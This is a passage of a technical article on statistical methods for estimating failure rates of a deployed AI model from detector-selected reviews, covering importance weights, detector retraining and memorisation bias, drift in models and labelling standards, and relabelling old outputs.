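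*DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from logs, points out that removing unsupported cases usually changes the target population. The restricted estimate therefore doesn't help someone looking for hidden positives in those cases. The covered region also grows with each new detector. The developer would have reported at least 500 failures per 100,000 outputs after period 1 and at least 800 after period 2, although the model behaved the same throughout. A comparison over time needs to use the same region in both periods, such as the outputs that A flags. Recall also depends on the region. B catches 700 of the 800 failures in the covered region, or 87.5%, but only 70% of all failures.

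Predicted labels can replace the missing ones, but without random review of these outputs, we can't correct errors in the predictions. Using the earlier predictor's figure of 920 failures in the "neither high" group would raise the estimate to 1,720.

### Taking a random sample later

If the developer kept the transcripts, the simplest fix is to review a random sample of the outputs that no rule covered. In the example, reviewing 1% of them, or 1,840 outputs across the two periods, would on average bring the estimate back to 1,000 with a standard error of 106, the same as if the random review had run from the start.

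A smaller sample may contain no failures. If a share p of the uncovered outputs are failures, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if the sample contains no failures, 3/n is an approximate upper limit on p with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

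If reviewers read 300 uncovered outputs and found no failures, the upper limit would be 1% of 92,000, or 920 failures per 100,000 outputs. The developer could then put the total between about 800 and 1,720. At the true rate in the example, a sample of 300 contains no failures more than half the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the uncovered outputs contain none. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can overestimate the frequency of unobserved side effects.

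With a sample of 1,000, the results would be as follows.

| Failures in the sample | Estimated missed failures per 100,000 outputs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 276 |
| 1 | 92 | 436 |
| 2 | 184 | 579 |
| 3 | 276 | 713 |

Adding 800 to the last column gives an approximate upper limit for the whole stream, since the covered part has a standard error of only about 35. If the developer has deleted the transcripts, the sample has to come from current traffic. It then gives an upper limit on the number of failures that the old detectors would miss today, and this limit applies to the earlier periods only if the model and its users have not changed since.

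## Detectors trained on the batches already collected

A developer usually trains each new detector on the labels already in the pool, which breaks the assumption of Strehl and colleagues that the selection rules do not depend on the data used for the estimate. If reviewers had read different outputs in period 1, detector B would have been different, and so would the selection rule in period 2. The optimality result of Kallus and colleagues also takes the rules as given. Own-rule weights stay exactly unbiased under retraining, but combined weights do not.

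### Own-rule weights after retraining

The own-rule weight of an output in batch 2 is one over its inclusion probability under detector B. When period 2 starts, B already exists and the developer has settled its threshold and review rates. The single-batch proof then applies to whichever B the retraining produced:

E[R/π_B, given everything that happened in period 1] = π_B/π_B = 1

The estimate for batch 2 is therefore right on average whatever happened in period 1, so it is also right on average across all possible outcomes of period 1.

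The proof holds only if the rule is fixed before the draw. If a developer lowers the threshold on Wednesday because reviewers found a cluster of failures on Tuesday, a new batch starts on Wednesday. The labels also should not determine when a batch ends. A developer who reads a simple random sample and stops at the twentieth failure overestimates the failure rate by about 5% on average.

### Combined weights after retraining

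The combined weight of an output in batch 1 depends on π_B, the chance that detector B would have sent it to review. Because B was trained on batch 1, the output's own label may have affected π_B.

Suppose one failure of the same type arrives in each of two periods, so the true rate is one per period. The first failure has a 50% chance of reaching review. If reviewers find it, the retrained detector always catches that type, so the second failure is certain to reach review. If they miss it, the second has a 10% chance. The own-rule estimate divides the number found in each period by that period's review probability, then averages the two results. The combined estimate divides the total number found by the sum of the two probabilities.

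| What happens | Chance | Own-rule estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in period 1, so also found in period 2 | 50% | (1/0.5 + 1/1) / 2 = 1.5 | 2/1.5 = 1.33 |
| Missed in period 1, found in period 2 | 5% | (0 + 1/0.1) / 2 = 5 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 |
| Missed in both periods | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.75 |

The combined estimate would average exactly 1 if the probability in period 2 were fixed at either 1 or 0.1, regardless of what happened in period 1. The shortfall comes from the failure in period 1. Whenever that failure is in the pool, the probability in period 2 is 1, so its weight is always the smaller one, 1/1.5. The larger weight, 1/0.6, applies only when reviewers missed that failure, so the failure never receives it.

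For two streams of equal size, the bias per failure is

π₁(1 − π₁) × (1/D₊ − 1/D₋)

where D₊ is the sum of the two inclusion probabilities if reviewers found the failure in period 1 and D₋ is the sum if they did not. Here it is 0.25 × (1/1.5 − 1/0.6) = −0.25. Retraining normally makes a detector better at catching what reviewers have already found, so D₊ is larger than D₋ and the estimate is too low. The error goes the other way if the developer reviews a type less often once it is familiar. Swapping the two probabilities in period 2 gives an average of 1.25.

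Even in this extreme case, the combined estimate is usually closer to the truth. Its typical error, including bias, is 0.73, compared with 1.17 for the own-rule estimate, which is right on average only because it occasionally equals 5.

### Why more labels reduce the bias

The bias depends on how much one label can change the later rule. Suppose n failures of the type arrive in each period, and the inclusion probability in period 2 is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of period 1 failures that reviewers found. The example above is the case n = 1, but with n = 100 one label changes the period 2 probability by only 0.009.

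| Failures of the type per period | Bias of the combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | 68% |
| 10 | −2.2% | 22% |
| 100 | −0.2% | 7% |

The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error. It still matters for failure types that reviewers have seen only once or twice, and for rules that a developer writes in response to a single incident.

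### Adaptive multiple importance sampling

Statisticians met this problem when they began improving their sampling distributions during a simulation. In *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009) proposed an algorithm that draws samples from one distribution, uses them to fit a better one, and repeats. After each round, it recalculates the weights of all samples, old and new, with the balance heuristic. They explain that the usual proof of unbiasedness fails because the weight of an early sample depends on samples drawn later. They could not work out how large the bias was or prove in general that it disappears. They proved convergence only for the case where the number of samples in the last round grows without limit while the earlier rounds stay fixed, and added that the algorithm should not be used that way.

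Their simulations suggest that the bias is worth accepting. They compared the algorithm with a version that gave each sample its own-rule weight, using a banana-shaped distribution in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. Over ten runs, the recalculated weights had lower mean squared error for all 18 estimated quantities. For one variance in five dimensions, the error was 6.8 with recalculated weights and 15.4 with own-rule weights. Some of the other differences were small relative to the spread between runs.

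Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proved convergence for a modified algorithm that fits each new distribution to the latest round only, using own-rule weights, and applies the combined weights once, at the end. The final estimate converges to the true value as the number of rounds grows if the distributions satisfy some regularity conditions and the sum of 1/Nₜ over the rounds is finite, where Nₜ is the number of samples in round t. Rounds of equal size make this sum infinite.

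In a test on population genetics data with 45 rounds and 100 repetitions, the modified algorithm came closer to the target distribution than both the original and a version that kept own-rule weights throughout. Marin and colleagues suspect that the original does worse because each round passes its bias on to the next. Their rounds grew steadily from 100 to 4,500 samples. That growth would be too slow for the theorem if the rounds continued forever, so the good result didn't depend on meeting the theorem's condition exactly.

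Only part of this carries over to detectors. The proof relies on the sampling distributions converging to a single best one, whereas developers keep changing detectors as the model and its users change. Training each detector on only the latest batch would also leave most of the pooled failures unused. A developer can still keep combined weights out of the training loop and use them only for the final estimate. The case for this is weaker than in simulation, because a poorly trained detector makes own-rule estimates noisier without biasing them.

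### Outputs from the detector's own training set

More labels do not help if the detector memorises them. A large classifier can learn to give a high score to each failure in its training set without getting better at catching similar ones. An output's own label then has a large effect on its score, however many other labels there are.

Suppose detector B in the two-detector example has memorised all 255 failures in batch 1 but scores new outputs as before. Re-scoring batch 1 with B then puts all of those failures above the threshold. The weight of each of the two failures that neither detector should flag drops from 50 to 1.96, and the weight of each of the 50 failures that only A should flag drops from 1.96 to 1. The combined estimate falls from 1,000 failures per 100,000 outputs to 856, and it would still be 856 with ten times as much data.

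The usual checks would probably miss this. The sum of 1/D(x) over all the reviewed outputs barely changes, because only 52 of the 6,410 weights are wrong. The own-rule estimate still averages 1,000, but the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 97 even when nothing is wrong, so a gap of 144 isn't conclusive.

Testing a detector on the outputs it was trained on is a separate mistake, which no weighting corrects. B was trained on batch 1 and would appear to have a recall of 100% there. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, distinguish the statistical bias from choosing which examples to label from the *overfitting bias* from measuring a model's loss on its own training data. Their weights remove only the statistical bias. Batch 2 is a fair test of B because B was not trained on it, and own-rule weights give the correct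 recall of 70%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Once the developer trains a detector C on both batches, neither is a fair test of C.

One remedy is cross-fitting on batch 1, which scores each output with a copy of B that was not trained on it. These scores replace B's own scores on batch 1 in both D(x) and the recall calculation. The result is approximate, because each copy is trained on less data than B and may behave slightly differently.

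Near-duplicates need to stay in the same part of the split, or a copy of the detector will be scored on attacks it was trained on in slightly different words. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) trained a classifier to predict which prompts would make a language model misbehave. They grouped the prompts by intent, so that the classifier never scored a prompt after training on another with the same intent. They sampled five responses to each of 5,694 prompts and ranked the prompts that had not yet produced a failure. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the failing prompts found in later testing for one model and 19% for another, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

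Cornuet and colleagues mention an exact remedy, which is to fit the sampling distributions to a separate set of samples. A developer could randomly assign half of each stream to training and half to estimation, and use only the training half to build detectors and choose thresholds and review rates. The estimation half then has no influence on the rules, so combined weights are unbiased there. But the standard error rises from 106 to 150, slightly worse than the 144 that own-rule weights achieve on the whole pool. Adding an own-rule estimate from the training half, with about 35% of the weight, lowers the standard error to about 120. The developer also has to train on half as many failures, which may be the larger drawback.

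### Choosing outputs one label at a time

Some teams label transcripts from a fixed archive one at a time, updating the classifier after each label and using it to help choose the next transcript. Machine-learning researchers call this *active learning* when the labels are for training a model. The selection rule can change after every label, and no transcript can be selected twice.

Farquhar and colleagues show that weighting each label by one over its selection probability gives a biased estimate when transcripts are drawn without replacement. Suppose an archive holds two transcripts, one of them a failure, and a reviewer reads both in random order. The selection probability is 1/2 for the first pick and 1 for the last, so the usual weights, which also divide by the archive size, are 1 and 0.5. The estimated failure rate is the average of the weighted labels, which is 0.5 if the failure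 comes first and 0.25 if it comes last. The average over the two orders is 0.375, but the true rate is 0.5.

Their corrected estimator, called LURE, averages the labels with the weights

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

where N is the size of the archive, M the total number of labels, m the position of the label in the sequence, and qₘ the chance with which the rule in force at that moment picked that transcript. If every pick is uniformly random, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Once the reviewer has read the whole archive, the weights are also 1, so the estimate for the two transcripts is exactly 0.5. LURE is unbiased as long as every remaining transcript has some chance of selection at each step. Like own-rule weights, it uses only the rule that made each pick and never a later one.

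Removing the bias did not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the corrected weights lowered the error on new data for linear regression. For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained on images of digits and clothing, it slightly worsened performance or left it about the same. Choosing hard examples makes the training loss look too high and overfitting makes it look too low, so without the weights the two errors partly cancelled out. Weighting the loss may therefore not improve how well a large detector ranks outputs. However, these were small image tasks, and the weights would still matter if the developer wanted to read the scores as probabilities.

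This trade-off doesn't arise in measurement. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used LURE to estimate how well a finished model performs from as few labels as possible. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts where the finished model is likely to be wrong, and the procedure samples those cases more often. Retraining the surrogate after every label doesn't bias the estimate, because the model under test never changes. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability for every case, so that a badly calibrated surrogate could not produce enormous weights.

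With image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. The choice of surrogate mattered in a test with only 250 training images, where using one network's own uncertainty to pick cases did worse than random sampling, while a simple random forest did better than every other surrogate. The forest made different mistakes from the network, so it could find cases where the network was confident and wrong. For the same reason, a detector that makes the same mistakes as the model under study would be poor at choosing which cases to label.

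Researchers have since extended active testing to language models. Broadwater and Broadwater list a 2025 method that uses a surrogate to choose test cases and two 2026 methods, one that samples in several stages and one that approximates *Neyman allocation*, which takes more labels from groups where results vary more. All three choose cases to measure a given model, so a detector trained on the resulting labels would still need fresh data for its own evaluation.

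### Confidence intervals

An estimate can be right on average and still have a misleading confidence interval. In the example with one failure per period, the own-rule estimate is 1.5 half the time and otherwise almost always 0, with an occasional 5. Period 2 adds no further uncertainty if reviewers found the period 1 failure, but a great deal if they missed it. The standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate has a bell-shaped distribution, and here it does not.

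The same problem arises in experiments that shift participants towards the treatment that seems to be working. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) warn that sample averages and estimates weighted by one over the selection probability can be biased or have heavy tails (extreme values are too common) in such data. They start from an estimator much like the predicted-label one, but with own-rule weights, and adjust the weights as the experiment proceeds to control how much each observation adds to the variance. The resulting test statistic is approximately normal in large samples.

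The theory behind own-rule weights is fairly reassuring when each batch is large. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), which studies how to evaluate classifiers when one class is very rare, lets the sampling rule depend on past labels. Its proof treats the accumulated error as a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next change is zero given everything so far. The proof shows that the estimate converges to the true value and, under further conditions, that its distribution is close enough to normal for approximate confidence intervals. A developer can therefore estimate the variance by summing the squared weighted contributions of the reviewed failures, without modelling how one detector led to the next.

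In the two-detector example, the rarity of failures is a bigger problem than retraining the detector. The own-rule average has a standard error of 144, which gives an interval of about 718 to 1,282. But nearly all of the variance comes from eight failures found by random review. Treating their number as a Poisson count and the rest of the estimate as known gives an interval of about 773 to 1,388, which extends much further above the estimate than below it.

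Intervals for combined weights have less theory behind them. Marin and colleagues prove that the estimate converges but don't establish how it is distributed around the true value. Follow-up work such as *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) replaces the random draws with quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread the sample points more evenly, but this isn't possible for outputs that arrive from users. An interval that treats the combined weights as fixed leaves out the bias, so it's reliable only when the bias is small compared with the standard error.

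A developer who compares twenty candidate thresholds on the pool and reports the gain from the best one will tend to overstate that gain, because the threshold that looks best does so partly by luck. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) constructs intervals, valid in large samples, for the gain from the best policy in a class over a baseline when the data come from an adaptive experiment. Measuring the chosen threshold on the next batch avoids the problem and requires no new theory.

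### Which weighting to use

Combined weights are the better choice if the developer trained the detectors on data outside the pool and moved thresholds for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as a shortage of reviewers. If the detectors were trained on earlier batches, combined weights are still better when each output's score under a later detector comes from a copy that was not trained on that output, and the labels used for each retraining include at least a few dozen examples of each type of failure that matters to the estimate.

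Own-rule weights are safer when a few labels caused a change of rule, or when the developer can't retrain the copies. But they need random review in every batch. Without it, the failures they miss are likely to matter more than any bias from retraining.

In intermediate cases, the developer can compare the likely bias with the gain in precision. Combined weights have the smaller typical error as long as the square of their bias is less than the difference between the two variances. In the example the difference is 20,600 − 11,184 = 9,416, so the bias must be below about 97 failures in 1,000. The memorising detector's bias of 144 exceeds this limit. With ten times as much data, the limit falls to about 31. The bias from ordinary retraining would fall faster than the limit, but the bias from memorisation would not fall at all, so as the pool grows it becomes more important to score outputs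 with detectors that were not trained on them.

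## When the outputs or the labelling standard change between batches

Using combined weights assumes that the batches are samples from one population. This assumption fails when the developer updates the AI model, when its users change, or when reviewers adopt a new definition of failure. The pooled estimate can then be wrong even if the developer recorded every detector version and review rate correctly. The same problem affects the evaluation of policies from logs. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025), estimates weighted by one over the selection probability can predict future performance only if the mix of inputs and the reward for each action on a given input stay constant.

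### What the combined estimate becomes

Let rₛ(x) be the share of stream s that consists of failures of kind x. On average, the combined estimate is

Σₓ Σₛ [Nₛπₛ(x) / D(x)] × rₛ(x)

The factor in square brackets is batch s's share of the expected reviews of outputs of kind x. If rₛ(x) is the same in every stream, these shares add up to 1 and drop out. Otherwise, each kind of output gets its own weighted average over the periods, with the most weight on the batch that reviewed that kind most. In the two-detector example, the estimate for outputs that only B scores high puts 98% of the weight on period 2 and 2% on period 1. The weights are reversed for outputs that only A scores high and equal for the other two groups.

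Suppose the failures that only B scores high double from 300 to 600 in one of the two periods.

| Period with 600 | True count, period 1 | True count, period 2 | True average | Own-rule average | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,294 |
| Period 1 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,006 |

In the first row, reviewers find 3 + 300 = 303 failures of this kind among 51,000 outputs, or 594 per 100,000. In the second row, they find 6 + 150 = 156, or 306 per 100,000. The own-rule average is right in both rows because it corrects each batch separately.

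The figure of 1,294 is close to the true count for period 2 only because the failures rose in a group that batch 2 covers well. If the failures that only A scores high had instead doubled from 100 to 200 in period 2, the true count would have risen to 1,100, while the combined estimate would have risen by 2, to 1,002.

### Measured changes in models and users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesired responses in production traffic by an estimated 65% for difficult mental-health conversations and about 80% for conversations about emotional reliance on AI. If a pool included batches from before and after that update, their failure rates would differ by a factor of about three in the first category and five in the second.

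Updates can also move the rate the other way. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to judge 15,555 health conversations from chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, the judge rated 10.9% of GPT-3.5's conversations as high-risk and 28.9% of GPT-5.1's, but only 13.8% of GPT-5.2's. Among 240 users who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share was 19.0% for GPT-5 and 27.8% for GPT-5.1. Newer models served later conversations, so the study could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of time.

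A developer whose product runs on a vendor's model might not know when the model has changed, because some updates leave no trace in the developer's records. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measures how often models try to persuade people on harmful topics, reports that Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while the researchers were designing the test. Between releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempts to persuade fell by about 50 percentage points on topics such as committing physical violence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, although its API name stayed the same.

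Users' behaviour changes too. In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the share of information-gathering requests fell from 22.7% to 11.3% over the study period. On Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the number of user messages per conversation grew about 1.5 times. Real-world events can also change the rate. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% of views to 0.20–0.21% in the first half of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* attributes to such events.

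### Measured changes in the labels

A few months earlier, Meta had reported a rise of similar size that came from changes to its review process. Adult nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says prevalence "appeared to increase" because the company had changed reviewer training and workflows, which affects how reviewers label samples. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for increases in nudity, violent content and bullying. Someone who saw only the two charts could not tell which increase was real.

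When failures are rare, it takes very little to produce such an increase. If reviewers in the example began to mark 3 in every 1,000 harmless outputs as failures, they would add 297 false failures per 100,000 outputs, about as many as the doubling in the table. Dobi and colleagues therefore watch their labeller's false-positive rate f at least as closely as its recall r. When f becomes too large to ignore, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction,

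true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

When a language model is used as a judge, its judgments can change abruptly between versions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score, by up to 133 points. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested two versions of Claude Opus on 24 research papers and found that their acceptance rates differed by 43 to 79 percentage points, depending on the instructions.

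It is hard to predict whether a newer judge will be stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. Across the three pairs, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

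### Deciding which period the estimate is for

A developer who wants the average over the whole history can use the own-rule average, which has a standard error of 144 in the first row of the table. The natural starting point for the current failure rate is batch 2 alone, which gives 1,300 with a standard error of 179. Batch 1 can improve this estimate only to the extent that period 1 resembled period 2.

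The developer has to know when the outputs or the labelling standard changed. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) studies how to estimate present performance by combining old logs with limited new data, and assumes that rewards change only at known dates. The equivalent for review data is to store the versions of the AI model and the labelling guidelines with every output, and to start a new batch when either changes, even if the selection rule stays the same.

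### Testing whether the batches agree

Before pooling, the developer can compare the batches' own-rule estimates. If T₁ and T₂ are the estimates and V₁ and V₂ their variances, the test statistic is

z = (T₂ − T₁) / √(V₁ + V₂)

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test doesn't use the combined weights, so the developer can run it before choosing how to pool.

The test is weak in the example. When the failures double in period 2, the difference is 300 and its standard error is about 288, so z is 1.04 on average, and the test detects the change only about 18% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require a difference of about 800 failures, or 80% of the original count. Dobi and colleagues can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between two seven-day windows, but they collect 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area.

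Testing each group separately avoids diluting a local change with noise from the rest of the stream. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality in a single topic, while one that tracked each topic separately did. Testing separately doesn't help much here, though. If nothing had changed, batch 1 should hold one in 51 of the failures that only B scores high, or about 6 of the 303. The shortfall is significant only if reviewers find at most one. They find 3 on average, so the test detects the shortfall less than one time in five.

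Reviewers read only 30 of the outputs that only B scores high in period 1. If the developer kept the transcripts, reviewers can now read another 300, chosen at random. They would find failures in about 10% of them, compared with 20% of the 1,500 from period 2, and a test on those two shares would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. The reviewers should use the current standard and include some outputs from batch 2, so that a change in labelling isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

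Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. Testing four groups at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time when nothing has changed. Li found that rerunning a z-test on a rolling window after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75% of streams with no change. He instead used a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results.

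A non-significant result doesn't show that the batches agree. In the average case above, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 265 failures to a rise of about 865, which includes both no change and an increase large enough to matter.

### Pooling only the groups that stayed the same

The developer can use combined weights for groups of outputs that probably did not change and the current batch alone for the rest. In the example, this means using only batch 2 to estimate the failures that only B scores high, and both batches to estimate the failures in the other three groups. The estimate for period 2 is then 400 + 100 + 600 + 200 = 1,300, with a standard error of about 109, compared with 179 from batch 2 alone.

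Failures that only A scores high and failures that neither detector scores high account for nearly all of the gain, in about equal parts. Reviewers find only about three of these failures in period 2, so a test on the existing labels is unlikely to detect a moderate change. Pooling is still reasonable if any change was moderate. If period 2 has 200 failures that neither detector scores high, pooling that group gives a smaller typical error than using batch 2 alone, as long as period 1 had fewer than about 356 such failures.

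The developer should choose which groups to pool based on what it knows about the change, for example that an update affected only answers about biology. If it instead pools whichever groups pass a test, the confidence intervals are too narrow because they don't account for the chance that the test missed a change.

A predictor trained on batch 1 can also supply labels for stream 2. Correcting its errors with batch 2's own-rule weights gives an unbiased estimate for period 2, whatever changed between batches. Like any predictor, it helps little unless it can identify the rare failures.

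### Reweighting old outputs to the current mix

Sometimes the mix of outputs changes but each kind of output fails as often as before. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, and the developer can correct for it without new labels. Let qₜ(x) be the share of stream t that consists of outputs of kind x, whether or not they are failures. The estimate for the current period c is then

Σₛ Σ y(x) q_c(x) / Σₜ Nₜ qₜ(x) πₜ(x)

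where the first two sums run over the batches and their reviewed outputs. If the mix is the same in every period, the q terms cancel and leave the combined weight. For a group of outputs, the formula amounts to multiplying the group's current size by the share of failures among all its reviewed outputs, old and new.

Suppose new users doubled the group of outputs that only B scores high, from 3,000 to 6,000, and the failures in it doubled too. Reviewers would have found 3 failures among 30 outputs in period 1 and 300 among 3,000 in period 2. The pooled failure rate is 10%, which gives the correct 600 failures for period 2. If the group had instead stayed at 3,000 outputs and its failure rate had risen to 20%, the correction would do nothing, because the mix would be unchanged. The developer can tell the two cases apart by running both detectors on the stored streams and counting the outputs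 in each group.

Under a fixed labelling standard, updating the AI model changes how often each kind of transcript appears, but not the correct label of any particular transcript. In principle, a model update is therefore also a covariate shift, but only if transcripts are described in enough detail to determine the label. Two detector scores and a topic are far from enough, since an updated model might produce more harmful answers with the same scores on the same topics. This makes the correction more believable after a change in users than after a change in the model. It can't help with a new kind of output, because the old batches contain no examples of it.

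### Relabelling old outputs under the new standard

If the definition of failure changed, the old labels answer a different question and reweighting can't fix them. Reviewers have to read some of the old outputs again. If they reread each old output with probability ρ, the pooled estimate under the new standard is

Σ y_old(x) / D(x) + Σ (y_new(x) − y_old(x)) / (ρ D(x))

The first sum covers all reviewed outputs, with batch 2's labels already on the new standard, and the second covers the reread ones. On average over the random choice of outputs to reread, the old labels cancel and the formula gives the same result as full relabelling. The formula assumes that the AI model and its users stayed the same.

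Suppose the doubling in the example came entirely from a broader definition that reviewers adopted in period 2. Of the 30 outputs in batch 1 that only B scores high, reviewers would now count about 6 as failures instead of 3. Adding the 300 failures from batch 2 gives 306/51,000, or 600 per 100,000 outputs. The pooled total is 1,300, which is correct for both periods under the new definition.

The developer should reread all 950 outputs that entered batch 1 through random review, but only a fifth of the 2,500 that detector A flagged. That takes 1,450 readings instead of 3,450. Rereading only a quarter of the randomly reviewed outputs would raise the weight of a newly recognised failure that neither detector scores high from 50 to 200.

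Rereading only the old failures is enough if the new definition is strictly narrower. Otherwise, rereading the outputs labelled harmless matters more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored 5,657 conversations twice, the second time with information about the user's health from earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while 5.6% to 9.9% of those first rated high-risk became low-risk, depending on the country. A team that had kept only the conversations first rated high-risk would have missed most of this change.

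Some labels will change when outputs are reread, even if the standard has not changed. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on difficult cases. If reviewers wrongly relabelled just 1% of the harmless outputs as failures, the measured failure rate in the example would double. A second reviewer should therefore check each newly found failure, especially those with large weights. Similarly, when their metric moves unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling on the same sample and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting the change as real.

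When a language model does the labelling, running the new version on all the old outputs is usually cheap, but the developer should first check that the new version is fit to use. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on outputs of known quality. If the new version shifts every score by about the same amount, the developer can adjust the old scores. If it ranks outputs in a different order, the developer has to score the old outputs again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. Sunkavalli tested for simple shifts in how harshly the model scores, and found that having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

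Regularly rescoring a fixed set of outputs with trusted labels can reveal changes in the standard as they happen. Li's monitor has the current judge score such a set at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect those scores, so any shift must come from the judge. When he replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. Human reviewers might recognise outputs they have seen before, so checking them this way would require a larger set to rotate through.

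## How much bias an unrecorded rule causes

All the corrections so far require the developer to know each output's inclusion probability. For a batch collected under an unrecorded rule, the developer can leave the outputs unweighted or guess the rule. In the two-detector example, a wrong guess can be almost as bad as no weighting.

### The bias of an unweighted pool

As before, π̄(x) is the inclusion probability of output x averaged over the streams, and y(x) is its label, 1 or 0. Let E be the average over all outputs in the streams, N in total. Reviewers read N × E[π̄] outputs on average, and N × E[π̄y] of them are failures, so in a large pool the raw failure rate is close to E[π̄y] / E[π̄]. Subtracting the true rate, E[y], gives

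bias = (E[π̄y] − E[π̄] E[y]) / E[π̄] = Cov(π̄, y) / E[π̄]

The covariance is positive if failures tend to have higher inclusion probabilities than other outputs. It is zero if reviewers choose outputs at random, whatever share they read, so losing the record of that share does not bias the raw failure rate.

In the example, E[π̄y] is 608/200,000 = 0.00304 and E[π̄] is 6,410/200,000 = 0.03205. With a true rate of 0.01, the covariance is 0.00272 and the bias is 0.085, which is the whole gap between the pool's 9.5% and the true 1%. A failure had a 30.4% chance of review, compared with 3.2% for an average output, so the raw rate is too high by a factor of 30.4/3.2, or about 9.5.

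The formula works for any quantity. For detector B's recall, the averages cover only failures, and y is 1 if B flags the failure. The covariance is 0.0637 and the average inclusion probability is 0.304. Dividing the first by the second gives a bias of 21 percentage points, so the recall in the raw pool is 91% instead of 70%.

If only one batch among many has an unrecorded rule, the bias is smaller but still considerable. Suppose a developer has ten streams of equal size, weights nine batches correctly and uses the raw rate of 11.9% for the tenth, a batch like batch 2. Averaging over the streams gives 2.1%, about twice the true rate.

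### More data around the wrong value

The same formula describes the error of any single sample, random or not, if π̄ is replaced by an indicator that is 1 for sampled items and 0 for the rest. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 and rewrites it as

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the quantity and being in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ within about 1/√N of zero, where N is the population size. Without random sampling, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. For a fixed ρ, the ratio of the error to the standard error of a random sample of the same size grows in proportion to √N.

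Meng applied this to polling for the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together had reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated ρ for Trump voters at about −0.005, meaning they were about 0.1 percentage points less likely to respond than other voters. At that correlation, the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. The true margin of error is about 5 points, but the usual formula gives 0.06.

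In the two-detector example, ρ is about 0.155, thirty times as large, because detectors are designed to select failures. By mean squared error, the raw failure rate from 6,410 reviewed outputs is about as accurate as an estimate from one or two outputs picked at random.

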